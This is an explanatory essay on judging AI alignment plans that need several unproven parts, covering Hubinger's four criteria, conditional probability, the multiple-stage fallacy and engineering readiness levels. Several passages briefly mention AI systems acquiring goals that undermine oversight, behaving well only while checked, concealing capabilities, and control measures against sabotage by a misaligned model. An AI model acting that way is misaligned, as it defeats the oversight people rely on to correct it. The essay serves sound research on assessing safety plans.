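# Judging AI alignment plans that need several unproven parts to work together

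## What it means for a safety plan to need several unproven parts

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Most of its open problems concern systems more capable than the people in charge of them. Developers train a model largely by rewarding outputs that people, or other models, judge to be good, and this breaks down once the judges can no longer evaluate the outputs. Perhaps nobody could check a year's research by a superhuman system, for example. Such a system could acquire goals that conflict with its developers' and undermine their oversight. Researchers disagree about how likely that is, as Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*.

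Nobody has a finished solution to AI alignment, but researchers are pursuing many agendas in parallel. An agenda is a research programme that explains how its results would let us build a powerful AI system and why we could trust that system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors, describes the field's priorities in four areas: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. It does not commit anyone to a single route to safe advanced AI.

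A safety case is narrower than a safety plan. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal version to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to advanced AI. The easiest case to make is that a system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Once a system is too capable for that argument, its developer has to argue either that safeguards would prevent one or that the system would not attempt harm. The second argument depends on alignment research that nobody has completed.

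A part is any technique, result or condition that an agenda or safety case relies on. A conjunctive plan fails if any one of its required parts fails. Several prominent plans look like this. Buhl and colleagues would train a system through debates between AIs. "Guaranteed safe AI" would combine a model of the world, a formal specification and a verifier. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps produce the evidence that the next is safe.

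### Taking a plan apart

Judging a safety plan starts with defining success, because the definition determines which parts the plan needs. If success only means that a certain system causes no catastrophe, then never building it counts as success. Hubinger (2020) rejects that standard in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* because doing nothing, though safe in itself, leaves the world facing the same risk as before. He wants a system that also reduces the danger from AI in general, for instance by helping with later alignment research. The parts needed also depend on the setting. Buhl and colleagues confine their argument to a research assistant inside an AI company, in conditions where a few mistakes can do only a little damage. Unlike a plan for a system that controls weapons, theirs can therefore tolerate a small rate of wrong answers.

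The reviewer next lists what has to be true for each step of the plan to work, then considers what would happen if one part failed while all the others worked. The part is required if the plan would fail too, substitutable if something else could do the same job, and helpful if the plan would only become more expensive or less likely to work.

One of the proposals in Hubinger's review, microscope AI, makes a good exercise. Developers train a model purely to predict some body of data. With transparency tools, which are methods for reading what goes on inside a neural network, they check that the model only predicts and does not search for ways to achieve some goal of its own (Hubinger calls such a search "optimization"). They then use the same tools to extract what the model has learned, and people act on that knowledge. No AI agent ever acts in the world. Hubinger does not mark the parts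 as required or otherwise, but his discussion supports something like this:

| Part | Needed for | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can train strong predictive models at a bearable cost | Usefulness | Required |
| Prediction and optimisation really are different things | Safety | Required |
| Tools reveal optimisation before the model can hide it | Safety | Required |
| Tools turn the model's internals into knowledge that people can use | Usefulness | Required |
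| Better-informed people can do the work that others would give to AI agents | Usefulness | Substitutable: people might use the knowledge to build other safe systems for that work |
| Customers pay extra for decisions made by humans | Usefulness | Helpful |

The plan needs transparency tools both to spot optimisation and to extract knowledge, and success at the first would not guarantee success at the second. The parts also differ in how far along they are. In 2020 Hubinger pointed to GPT-2, an early language model, as a sign that training strong predictors would be feasible. Developers now train them routinely, so that part is no longer uncertain. The plan also relies on a distinction between prediction and optimisation that may not exist, because a model good enough to answer "what is the best action for this agent?" probably has to run some kind of search.

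The column for safety and usefulness matters because a failed safety part may let the system do harm, while a failed usefulness part leaves it idle. One usefulness part is the stability condition in the debate method of Buhl and colleagues, which requires, roughly, that small changes in the probabilities fed into a computation do not change its result. Where the condition fails, the method returns no answer. That is safe, but if it happened on most of the questions that matter, the developer would have strong reason to switch to a less careful system. A missing usefulness part can therefore still lead to harm, through the system people use instead.

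### Hubinger's four criteria

Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, evaluated all 11 proposals on the same four criteria. He thought all four were necessary in any account of how to build safe advanced AI with current machine learning.

- Outer alignment: the training objective is a good one, so that people would be happy with a model that really did pursue it.
- Inner alignment: training produces a model that does pursue that objective, and not some other aim that happened to score well.
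- Training competitiveness: a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could afford the training method without throwing the lead away.
- Performance competitiveness: the finished system can do the jobs for which people want advanced AI.

Failing any one of these looks fatal, each for a different reason. Without outer alignment, training can go exactly to plan and still produce an AI we don't want. For example, if agents are rewarded for following instructions, the best performers may be those that obey only because it brings them resources. Without inner alignment, the model may have learned a different objective even if the intended one is flawless, perhaps to behave well while anyone is checking. If a proposal fails on training competitiveness, it slows down its users, and somebody less cautious builds powerful AI first.

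The last criterion is the easiest to underrate, and Hubinger's discussion of "STEM AI" shows why it matters. This proposal would train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics, so that it never learns to model people and is worse at tricking them. The model might cure diseases, but it could not do alignment research, because its safety comes from never thinking about humans. Hubinger fears that the technology it produced would make other advanced AI easier to build without making that AI any more likely to be aligned.

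Still, a plan can remain viable without passing all four tests. Hubinger judges that microscope AI and STEM AI are probably not outer aligned, but he still considers both viable because checks on the model during training might prevent the bad behaviour from ever appearing. For those two proposals, a strong enough result on inner alignment would make up for the lack of outer alignment. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023) summarises an essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner that raises a sharper objection. He argues that each step in the strategy of writing what we want into a training objective, training on it, and getting the AI to care about that objective alone contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If he is right, an assessor who treats both kinds of alignment as required makes the problem look harder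 than it is. Anyone who divides a plan into parts needs to justify that division, because it is a claim about the plan.

An international agreement or a publicly funded monopoly could also make training competitiveness unnecessary, because a team without rivals can't be overtaken. Hubinger reasonably leaves global coordination out of his review, but that is partly why his criteria seem so strict.

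He has since revised the vocabulary. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, replaces training competitiveness with "implementation competitiveness", meaning how hard the proposal is to carry out. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a November 2025 essay that began as an internal document at Anthropic, he treats outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of preventing models from generalising in misaligned ways. By his account, developers had not yet really faced the first problem and had faced the second only in an easy form, because the misalignment in models of the time was easy to notice. Eight months later, Casper and Mindermann were already describing behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical challenge for safety testing, so an assessment of how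 mature a part is needs to be dated.

### Parts that plans leave out

Technical proposals tend to list technical parts, but almost all of them also require that somebody can afford the method, that developers adopt it, and that it is ready in time.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up, often performance, to make a system safe. Their extreme example is a policy of building only AI as weak as that of 2010, which would be very safe but which hardly anyone would follow. More serious proposals have the same problem. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general ways of failing. The two with the fewest failure modes were Scientist AI, a design for a system that explains and predicts but does not act, and iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into pieces that weaker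 AIs can handle. These were also the two with a prohibitive safety tax. Dung and Mai call the comparison exploratory, and other researchers might score the techniques differently, but the pattern is a reason not to rank plans on technical merit alone.

Adoption can fail even when the method exists. Casper and Mindermann report that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. For child safety and image-based abuse, they consider the science comparatively mature and name adoption and standardisation among the main obstacles. Even a good method fails the plan if it arrives after the system it was meant for. In a 2025 essay, Hubinger supports using AI to do alignment research but warns that a race between developers may leave too little time for the results.

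Published plans rarely state the assumptions they depend on. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether a policy stated the assumptions needed for the company's assurance processes, the measures meant to give positive evidence that it will not lose control of its systems. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, for recognising that there are such assumptions, though it did not set them out for particular processes. The scores cover the policies as they stood in late 2025. Company staff may well know more than the policies disclose, but an outsider judging a plan would have to work out the missing assumptions without their help.

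Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on tests at release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a test such as firing birds at an engine is one step among many. If they are right, the parts of an AI safety case should also include choices about training data and the organisation that runs the training.

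### Conjunctive and redundant plans

A plan is redundant when it has several parts and only one, or a few, must work. In Dung and Mai's example, a system has ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, and any one of them is enough to keep it safe. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

If the plan instead needs all of the same ten techniques to work, and each still has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten work is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The plan now fails nearly two times in three, even though the techniques are as reliable as before.

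The comforting figure depends heavily on independence. As Dung and Mai go on to say, if the ten techniques always fail in the same circumstances, the redundant plan fails 10% of the time, exactly as often as a single technique would. (The conjunctive plan, oddly, then does much better than before, since it also fails only 10% of the time.)

Most actual plans mix the two forms. Safety engineers use the term "defence in depth" for several layers of protection, where one layer can catch what another misses, and Casper and Mindermann organise their priorities this way. Hubinger's 2025 essay treats "control", which aims to make sabotage difficult even for a misaligned model, as a second layer in case alignment fails. Buhl and colleagues suggest that several independent arguments might add up to a decent safety case even if each has flaws. But an added technique counts as a layer only if it can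 protect the system without the others, at least against some failures, and can operate alongside them. Dung and Mai point out that techniques don't always meet the second condition. Some fit easily into the way companies now train models, while debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process. Making these techniques compatible is therefore another required part of any plan that combines them.

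### Why look to engineering

No one has yet carried out a plan for aligning superhuman AI, so there is no record of how often such plans work. Other fields do have records of projects that depended on immature technology. Four kinds of evidence from them bear on conjunctive plans:

- technology readiness levels, which score a technology from 1 (basic principle observed) to 9 (proven in real operation), and the histories of projects that went ahead with low scores;
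- first-of-a-kind industrial plants, where engineers had to make several new processes run as one;
- cost and schedule records, which allow a forecast from the outcomes of comparable projects;
- accidents and failures in which supposedly separate parts turned out to depend on one another.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) stresses that machine-learning systems have neither modularity nor encapsulation. An engineer can test a pump on a bench and expect it to work much the same way inside the plant. A training technique, however, changes a network's weights, which any other technique may also change, and short patches to the code cannot make the result free of errors. Figures from pumps and plants are therefore harder to apply to AI, but that gives little reason to think combining parts will be easier in AI. Stelling and colleagues add that older industries became safer by learning from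 accidents, whereas some AI accidents might be irreversible, and an advanced system might conceal what it can do.

Some differences favour AI. Researchers can revise a training method and retest it on a small model in days, while the owners of a chemical plant may wait years to correct a design. A failure rate from one field is therefore weak evidence about the other until someone shows that those failures have the same cause in both.

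## The probability that every part works, and how the calculation goes wrong

An assessor who knows only how reliable each part is can't calculate the probability that every part works, because parts can fail together or separately.

The general formula takes dependence into account. Suppose a plan needs three parts, A, B and C. Write P(A) for the probability that A works, and P(B|A) for the probability that B works given that A does. Then

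P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A,B)

This is the chain rule. It holds however the parts depend on one another, and it gives the same answer whichever part comes first. The last factor is the probability that C works in a world where A and B have both worked, which may be very different from the world the assessor expects. If the parts are independent, the success of A is no evidence about B, so P(B|A) equals P(B) and the formula becomes P(A) × P(B) × P(C). Most people have this product in mind when they "multiply the probabilities". But independence is doubtful in alignment, where Dung and Mai warn that techniques may share their failure conditions.

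Microscope AI needs its transparency tools to do two jobs, catching optimisation and extracting knowledge. If an assessor gives each job a 0.4 chance (the numbers are invented) and treats them as independent, the probability that both work is 0.16. But if the tools can do the first job, the science of reading neural networks must have gone well, so the second becomes more likely too, perhaps 0.7. The joint probability is then 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, nearly twice as high.

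### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

Often nobody knows the conditional probabilities. Two limits still hold.

The plan can't be more likely to work than its weakest part, because whenever all the parts work, that part works too. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule and describe it as perhaps the simplest law of probability.

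The lower limit on the probability that every part works is 1 minus the sum of the parts' failure probabilities, or zero if that sum is more than 1. The plan fails if any part fails, and the probability of that is at most the sum, because adding the probabilities counts cases with several failures more than once.

If a plan needs five parts and each has a 0.8 probability of working, the plan's chance of success depends on how the failures are related. If the parts are independent, the plan works with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33. If they all fail in the same circumstances, it works with probability 0.8. The lower limit is zero, because the five failure probabilities of 0.2 add up to 1 and so can cover every case if no two parts fail together. This could happen if a laboratory had enough computing power to finish only four of the five parts and drew lots to decide which one to drop. Each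 part would have an 80% chance of being ready, but the plan would always fail because one part would be missing.

| Number of parts | Joint probability at 0.8 each, if independent | Possible range at 0.8 each | Needed from each part for a joint 0.9, if independent | Needed from each part to guarantee a joint 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.949 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0 to 0.80 | 0.979 | 0.98 |
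| 10 | 0.11 | 0 to 0.80 | 0.990 | 0.99 |

If five parts each have a 0.98 probability of working, the probability that all five work is between 0.90 and 0.98 however the parts depend on one another, so an assessor can mostly ignore dependence. At 0.8 each, dependence matters more than anything else in the calculation. Plans made of unproven parts are like the second case, and an assessor who reports "33%" for one of them is relying mostly on the assumption that the parts are independent.

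The table also shows how reliable each part of a conjunctive plan must be. A part with a 98% chance of working fails about once in 50 comparable attempts, and a technique that does not exist yet has no track record to support such an estimate. A 90% chance for each part would give the whole plan a 90% chance only if all the failures coincided.

### Six stages of doom

In August 2015 Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. A wiki article titled *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive: the early "free-for-all", heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame at the party convention. Silver gave Trump no more than a 50% chance of surviving each stage. Multiplying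 six 50% chances gives 1/64, or about 1.6%.

By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. If his chance of passing each of the last two had still been 50%, his chance of winning the nomination would have been 25%. Prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put it at 74%, and he won.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the case that month to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, assigns each a probability, multiplies them, and gets a small number. Yudkowsky thinks this method can make almost any event look unlikely, including events that then happen. He accepts that a low starting figure for Trump may have been reasonable, since many people were surprised, but he sees three faults in the steps that led to it.

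The worst mistake is to multiply unconditional probabilities, when each probability should assume that the earlier stages succeeded. When Silver considered the fifth stage, he was probably picturing the Trump of August 2015, whom he expected to fade. He should have pictured a Trump who had already won the early states and outlasted most of his rivals. Yudkowsky adds that people who know this rule still break it, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one.

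An experiment supports him on that. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, asked 60 Princeton undergraduates, in three groups of 20, how likely it was that Bill Clinton had won (or lost) particular swing states in the 1992 election. The first group had no other information and averaged 0.51. The second group was asked to suppose that Clinton had won (or lost) another swing state, and averaged 0.53. The third group watched the experimenter look up the real result in that other state, and averaged 0.64. Students who learned the result were also more accurate, while those who only supposed it did about as well as someone who answers 0.5 every time.

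As an illustration only, if the same gap appeared at each of the four later steps of a five-part plan, the plan's estimated chance of success would be 4% using the figures from supposing and 9% using the figures from learning. In two other experiments, students guessed what was on a half-hidden card, and supposing made their estimates less accurate but not lower on average. The underestimate seems to arise when one success is evidence that others will follow. That is plausible for elections, and I would guess most assessors agree that it is plausible for research programmes too.

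The second fault is that people tend to avoid extreme probabilities and pick something in the middle, so a longer list of stages produces a lower answer. Suppose a part has a 90% chance of working and an assessor splits it into ten steps, each of which then needs a probability of about 0.99. An assessor who gives each step 0.95, feeling that nothing in research deserves more, will get 0.60 for the same part, or 0.36 after splitting it into 20 steps. The markets' 74% for Trump implied roughly 90% for the delegates and then 80% for the convention, and Yudkowsky points out that those numbers would have sounded overconfident from a pundit. He also thinks that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add stages.

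The remaining fault is to ignore alternative routes, which makes a stage look required when something else could replace it. Yudkowsky did not think this had mattered much in Silver's case. The wiki article gives it a larger role, because Trump won so many delegates that there was no convention fight and the sixth stage was unnecessary. One could equally say that the sixth stage had a conditional probability close to 1.

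Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, identified a problem that anyone could have spotted in August 2015. Seventeen candidates were running for the Republican nomination, and all of them had to get through stages such as gaining attention, withstanding scrutiny and winning early states. If each candidate had a 50% chance of getting through each of six stages, their chances of winning would add up to only about 27%, although somebody had to win. Nate Silver could have answered that Trump was weaker than the rest, but Trump was leading the polls at the time.

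According to *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016), Silver wrote in a later account of the mistake that the early figures were "subjective odds" turned into percentages, with no statistical model behind them. He had not built a model because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and the data were patchy. Anyone estimating the chances of an alignment plan has even less data.

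### Is it really a fallacy?

Yudkowsky advises people not to use the method at all. His other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work for him. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had avoided most of these faults. A footnote in his original post explained that his probabilities were conditional. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He had left out other routes because he could find none that mattered, and he put the chance of physical revival, without scanning the brain into a computer, below 0.1%. He also said he was not a motivated sceptic, because he wanted cryonics to work and had decided what probability would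 make him sign up before he did the calculation.

Kaufman conceded that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he corrected in a later version. He also agreed that it is really hard to imagine having seen A, B and C happen, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post illustrated the difficulty. Kaufman's numbers implied about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would have to be a reason, perhaps that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make almost every later obstacle smaller. Kaufman would have had to think of that explanation and then adjust all his remaining estimates for it.

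Kaufman defended the method by pointing out that businesses routinely multiply the rates at each step to estimate how many website visitors will buy something. He reports that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. In the discussion that followed, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters broke questions down like this all the time. But the website example is weaker support than it seems, because an alignment plan has no data like a shop's. A shop can count thousands of visitors at each step, and it counts only those who passed the previous step, so it can measure the conditional rates instead of having to imagine them.

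*Multiple stages of fallacy* (AronT, 2023) treats the question more systematically and argues, with 75% confidence, that the method does give answers that are too low. It gives little weight to alternative routes as an explanation, arguing that most outcomes people analyse this way do mostly require the listed stages. Instead, it attributes the error to the conditional probabilities. An assessor's estimates for different stages come from the same general habits of thought, such as a belief that technology tends to advance in sudden jumps. If those habits have led to three wrong guesses, the assessor should distrust them on the fourth, but people find it much easier to revise a fact than a habit.

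AronT compares this to a trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, on Walmart on Tuesday and on Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even if the reasons for the four bets are unrelated. Similarly, if three parts of a safety plan have worked when a critic expected them to fail, the critic should give the plan's designers some trust about the fourth, even if the critic can't see how it would work. By the same reasoning, if an early part fails, the critic should trust the designers less about later ones. On this account the method is unbiased if the conditional probabilities are right, and AronT had seen no good evidence about how often they are wrong in practice.

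None of this undermines the chain rule, which is a theorem. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the name conflates breaking an event into stages with the mistakes people make while doing so. That seems right, and the name does some harm, because people can use it to dismiss an estimate for having many stages when they should be looking for a wrong number. An assessor who refuses to break a plan down still has to guess the probability of the whole, and may never notice how many things have to go right.

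### The same error with "or"

A model of a disaster can be conjunctive or disjunctive, and *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives an AI example of each. The conjunctive example is from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, who models a catastrophe from power-seeking AI as the result of six conditions that must all hold. The disjunctive example is from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who lists several conditions, any one of which would be enough for a disaster.

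A long list of events joined by "or" inflates the estimated probability, just as a long list joined by "and" shrinks it. If there are twenty independent routes to disaster, each with a 5% probability, disaster is 64% likely. If the right figure for each was 1%, the total should have been 18%. Few people would worry about writing 5% instead of 1%, but here that error more than triples the result. Adding the twenty 5% estimates would give 100%, which is even further off, because addition is correct only if no two routes can occur together.

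A conjunctive plan succeeds only if all its parts work, and it fails if any part fails. Overestimating the chance that every part works is therefore the same error as underestimating the chance that at least one fails. A critic who says "there are 20 ways this could go wrong" is doing the same calculation as one who multiplies 20 chances of success, and both results depend on how small each chance of failure is.

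Which side benefits depends on what the stages lead to. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* accuses a blogger of the multiple-stage fallacy for splitting the path to an AI catastrophe into five stages and concluding that the risk is low. Even at 90% per stage the product is only 59%, and at 80% it is about one in three. Used that way, the method makes people calmer about AI, whereas applied to an alignment plan it makes them gloomier. (The blogger's defence, which the critique quotes, was Kaufman's: each estimate was conditional on the earlier stages.)

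### How people judge conjunctions without doing the sum

The fallacy makes conjunctions look too unlikely. Psychologists have spent 50 years finding the opposite.

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between gambles. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, their 1974 survey of such biases, describe the three kinds of bet:

- drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red (probability 0.50);
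- drawing a red marble seven times in a row, putting it back each time, from a bag that is 90% red (0.48);
- drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red (0.52).

A significant majority preferred the bet on seven in a row to the bet on a single draw, and people also preferred the single draw to the bet on at least one success in seven draws. Most of them thus chose the worse bet both times. The chances of winning differed by only two percentage points in each pair, so the choices would have cost them little, but they show which way people lean.

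Tversky and Kahneman explain this by anchoring, the tendency to start from an available number and adjust it too little. Here people start from the 90% and don't lower it enough. Tversky and Kahneman thought this bias was especially important in planning, because a plan such as developing a new product needs a whole series of steps to succeed, and people who overestimate the probability that they all will are too optimistic about the plan.

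*Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) later measured the size of the error. In its experiment, 29 students at the University of Basel watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes, then estimated the chance of drawing a given marble from one box and a given pair from two. On average, they overestimated the chance of single draws by 0.03 to 0.04 and of pairs by 0.18. A second round of watching and estimating helped them rank the pairs from likely to unlikely, but they still overestimated the chance of pairs by 0.17.

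Most of the students whose answers were consistent enough to analyse gave estimates that fitted a weighted average better than a product. The average the researchers tested puts 80% of the weight on the less likely event and 20% on the other. For two events with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the right answer is 0.40 and the weighted average is 0.56. People may also average when they judge a longer plan, though this is a guess. Any average of five probabilities of 0.8 is 0.8, whereas their product is 0.33.

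In a second experiment, with 41 students, one group could see their own estimates for the single draws while judging the pairs, and the other had to remember them. The first group overestimated the probability of the pairs by 0.08, and the second by 0.20. But seeing the estimates helped only some students. In the last round, six of the 20 who could see them still rated the pair as more likely than one of its parts in over 90% of cases.

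These results are consistent with Yudkowsky's argument. People tend to overrate a plan when they read it and form an impression of its chances, but they may underrate it when they write down a probability for each stage and multiply, if those probabilities are unconditional or too cautious. The marble experiments can't show the second error, because the draws were independent and the students had seen how often each colour came up, so multiplying was the correct method.

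### Authors and critics

People are more likely to overrate an agenda if they wrote it. Besides the bias towards conjunctions, there is good evidence that researchers expect too much of their own projects. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked the leaders of newly registered medical trials for the probability of three outcomes, then checked what happened.

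| Outcome | Trials | Average forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant result in favour of the treatment | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% |
| Recruited the planned number of patients | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% |
| Finished by the planned date | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% |

The leaders' forecasts of the scientific result scored no better than answering 50% every time, and their forecasts of recruitment and timing scored considerably worse. Only about one in six of the invited researchers took part, so the figures may not represent all trial leaders. Medical trials are also much more routine than alignment research, which might make alignment researchers either more careful or more mistaken. Still, these limitations don't easily explain a gap of 59 percentage points on timing, which matters because a safety plan has to be ready on time.

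The trial leaders had some ability to predict which trials would produce a positive result, but hardly any to predict which would finish on time. An author's view of which technical parts are strongest may therefore be useful even when all the author's probability estimates are too high.

A critic who multiplies the probabilities of a long list of stages is more likely to underrate the plan. Critics choose how many stages to list, and they know less about other ways a team could solve a problem. They also find it harder to imagine that the early parts have worked, because they don't expect them to. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about authors. It consists of an experiment on supposing, a few well-known cases, and arithmetic showing how sensitive long products are to small changes in their factors. Nobody seems to have collected a large set of multi-stage forecasts and compared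 them with what happened, as Kaufman asked people to do in 2016. A critic who skips the calculation and judges only whether the plan sounds plausible is as likely as anyone else to make the marble-bag error.

If an author gives a plan a 60% chance of working and a critic gives it 5%, both estimates could come from the same view of the technology. Five parts at 0.9 each multiply to 0.59, while 13 parts at 0.8 each multiply to 0.055. Averaging the two estimates is therefore not a good way to resolve the difference.

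### A procedure

The following steps deal with the faults one at a time. They continue the microscope AI example and its invented numbers.

1. Write down what counts as success, a quick estimate for the whole plan, and the probability at which the decision would change. Kaufman's threshold served this purpose. Doing it first makes it harder to add stages until the answer looks right.

2. List only the required parts, and merge any that would almost certainly succeed or fail together. If two people split the plan differently, they should still get about the same total, and if they don't, the finer list probably contains numbers that are too cautious.

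3. Put the parts in order and estimate each one given that all the earlier ones have worked. Before writing each number, write a sentence explaining why the earlier parts worked. "Tools for reading neural networks improved much faster than I expected" leads to a different estimate from "the team got lucky with one model".

4. Repeat the estimates in another order. The chain rule gives the same answer either way, so a mismatch exposes a mistake. The assessor of microscope AI gave 0.4 for catching optimisation and 0.7 for extracting knowledge once that had worked, a total of 0.28. Starting from the other end, the assessor gives 0.4 for extracting knowledge and, say, 0.5 for catching optimisation once that has worked. The total is now 0.20, so at least one of the four numbers has to change.

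5. Allow extreme values, and check them by counting. A probability of 0.98 means one failure in 50 similar cases. If a part is something that developers already do routinely, like training a strong predictive model, 0.98 may be too low. If nobody has done it once, there should be a good argument for any number that high.

6. Add the alternative routes. Suppose that a different method of extracting knowledge would work in 30% of the cases where the first method fails. The chance that one or the other works is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79, and the total rises from 0.28 to about 0.32. Routes that avoid the plan altogether belong in a separate figure, because they affect how safe the world is without making this plan any better.

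7. Do the multiplication on paper, with every estimate in view, and report the limits next to the result. For two parts at 0.4 the limits are 0 and 0.4, so no assumption about dependence can make the original two-part plan more likely to work than not.

8. Check the method on rival plans. If only one of several agendas can be the first to succeed, their chances of being first can't add up to more than 1. If they add up to very little, the assessor should be able to say why all of them will probably fail, or else look for the caution that crept into every estimate.

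9. Have the author and a critic fill in the same list separately, then swap one number at a time and see how far the total moves. If most of the gap comes from a single part, they should test that part next.

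## Readiness levels and what happens when immature technology enters development

A part's chance of working depends partly on how much of it people have already demonstrated. Engineers record this with technology readiness levels (TRLs), which NASA began to develop in the 1970s and the US Department of Defense later adopted for weapons. Each level stands for a successful demonstration. The right-hand column below, which isn't part of the standard scale, roughly adapts the levels to techniques for training or monitoring AI models.

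| Level | What somebody has shown | Rough equivalent for an alignment technique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A basic principle holds | Researchers notice a regularity in how models learn |
| 2 | The principle has a possible use | A paper proposes a way to make models safer with it |
| 3 | The key function works in an analysis or experiment | It works in a toy model |
| 4 | A component works in the laboratory | It works on small or older models, in tests that its inventors built |
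| 5 | A component works in a relevant environment, which imitates real conditions | It works on a model like the intended one, in tests unlike its training |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | It works as part of a full training or monitoring process, in a realistic trial |
| 7 | A prototype works in the operational environment, where people will use it | It works on the intended model, in limited real use |
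| 8 | The finished system passes its qualification tests | The finished model passes its release tests |
| 9 | The system works in real operation | It keeps working through ordinary use |

A technology moves up a level when the next demonstration succeeds. Calculations can support a claim to level 3, but from level 4 onwards only completed tests count.

The level applies to a technology in a particular use. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the most expensive weapon programmes every year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) quotes the Department of Defense's definition, under which a technology is "critical" if the system depends on it and either the technology or its application is new or especially risky. Familiar equipment can therefore be critical. A battery that has powered cars for years is at level 9 in cars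 but might start again at level 4 on a probe to Jupiter.

Readiness levels aren't probabilities of success, so level 6 doesn't mean a 60% chance. The step from 6 to 7 may also take far longer than the step from 3 to 4. Averaging the levels doesn't help either, because a plan whose parts average 6 may include one at level 2 that all the others must wait for. When a programme has several critical technologies, GAO's chart of their progress shows only the lowest level.

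### Where technologies get stuck

At level 4 a component works in a laboratory, where its inventors control the temperature, the power supply and the test itself. By level 7 a prototype of the whole system works where people will use it. In between, engineers have to rebuild the component at its real size and weight, expose it to conditions they don't control, and connect it to other equipment. Any of these changes can reveal faults that didn't appear in the laboratory. If several happen at once, it is also hard to tell which one caused a failure.

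The Airborne Laser had this problem. The US military wanted to carry a high-energy laser on a modified Boeing 747 and destroy enemy missiles soon after launch. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) reports that the aircraft depended on seven critical technologies and that officials said it needed all of them before it could enter service, which made it a conjunctive plan. One technology was fully mature, and the programme office rated the other six as nearly mature.

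In November 2004 engineers fired all six modules of the laser together, but too briefly to predict its power. About a year later they held the beam for more than ten seconds at 83% of the design power, which officials considered good enough for most of the intended range. The engineers then had difficulty joining the laser to the equipment that aims it, and the first attempt to shoot down a missile slipped to late 2008. That flight, the programme's hardest test, was also supposed to be the first demonstration in real conditions of all seven technologies, six of which were already described as "nearly mature".

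Part of the difficulty is organisational. A laboratory can publish a result at level 4 and move on, but the managers of a programme with a delivery date want technology at level 7. In 2026 GAO found that expensive weapon programmes had no good alternative way to mature technologies between those levels, so they did the work inside programmes that were supposed to be fast. Alignment research probably has the same gap. An academic group can show that a technique works on a small open model, but it usually can't test the technique in the training of a frontier model.

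### What happened to programmes that started early

GAO's 2006 review covered 52 weapon systems representing a combined investment of more than $850 billion. GAO counted a technology as mature if it had been demonstrated in an operational environment (readiness level 7). The Department of Defense objected that its own policy required only a demonstration in a relevant environment (level 6), so GAO repeated the comparison with that standard. The costs here are for research, development and testing, and cost growth is measured from the first full estimate.

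| Critical technologies when development began | Share of programmes | Average cost growth |
|---|---|---|
| All at level 7 or above | 10% | 4.8% |
| At least one below level 7 | 90% | 34.9% |
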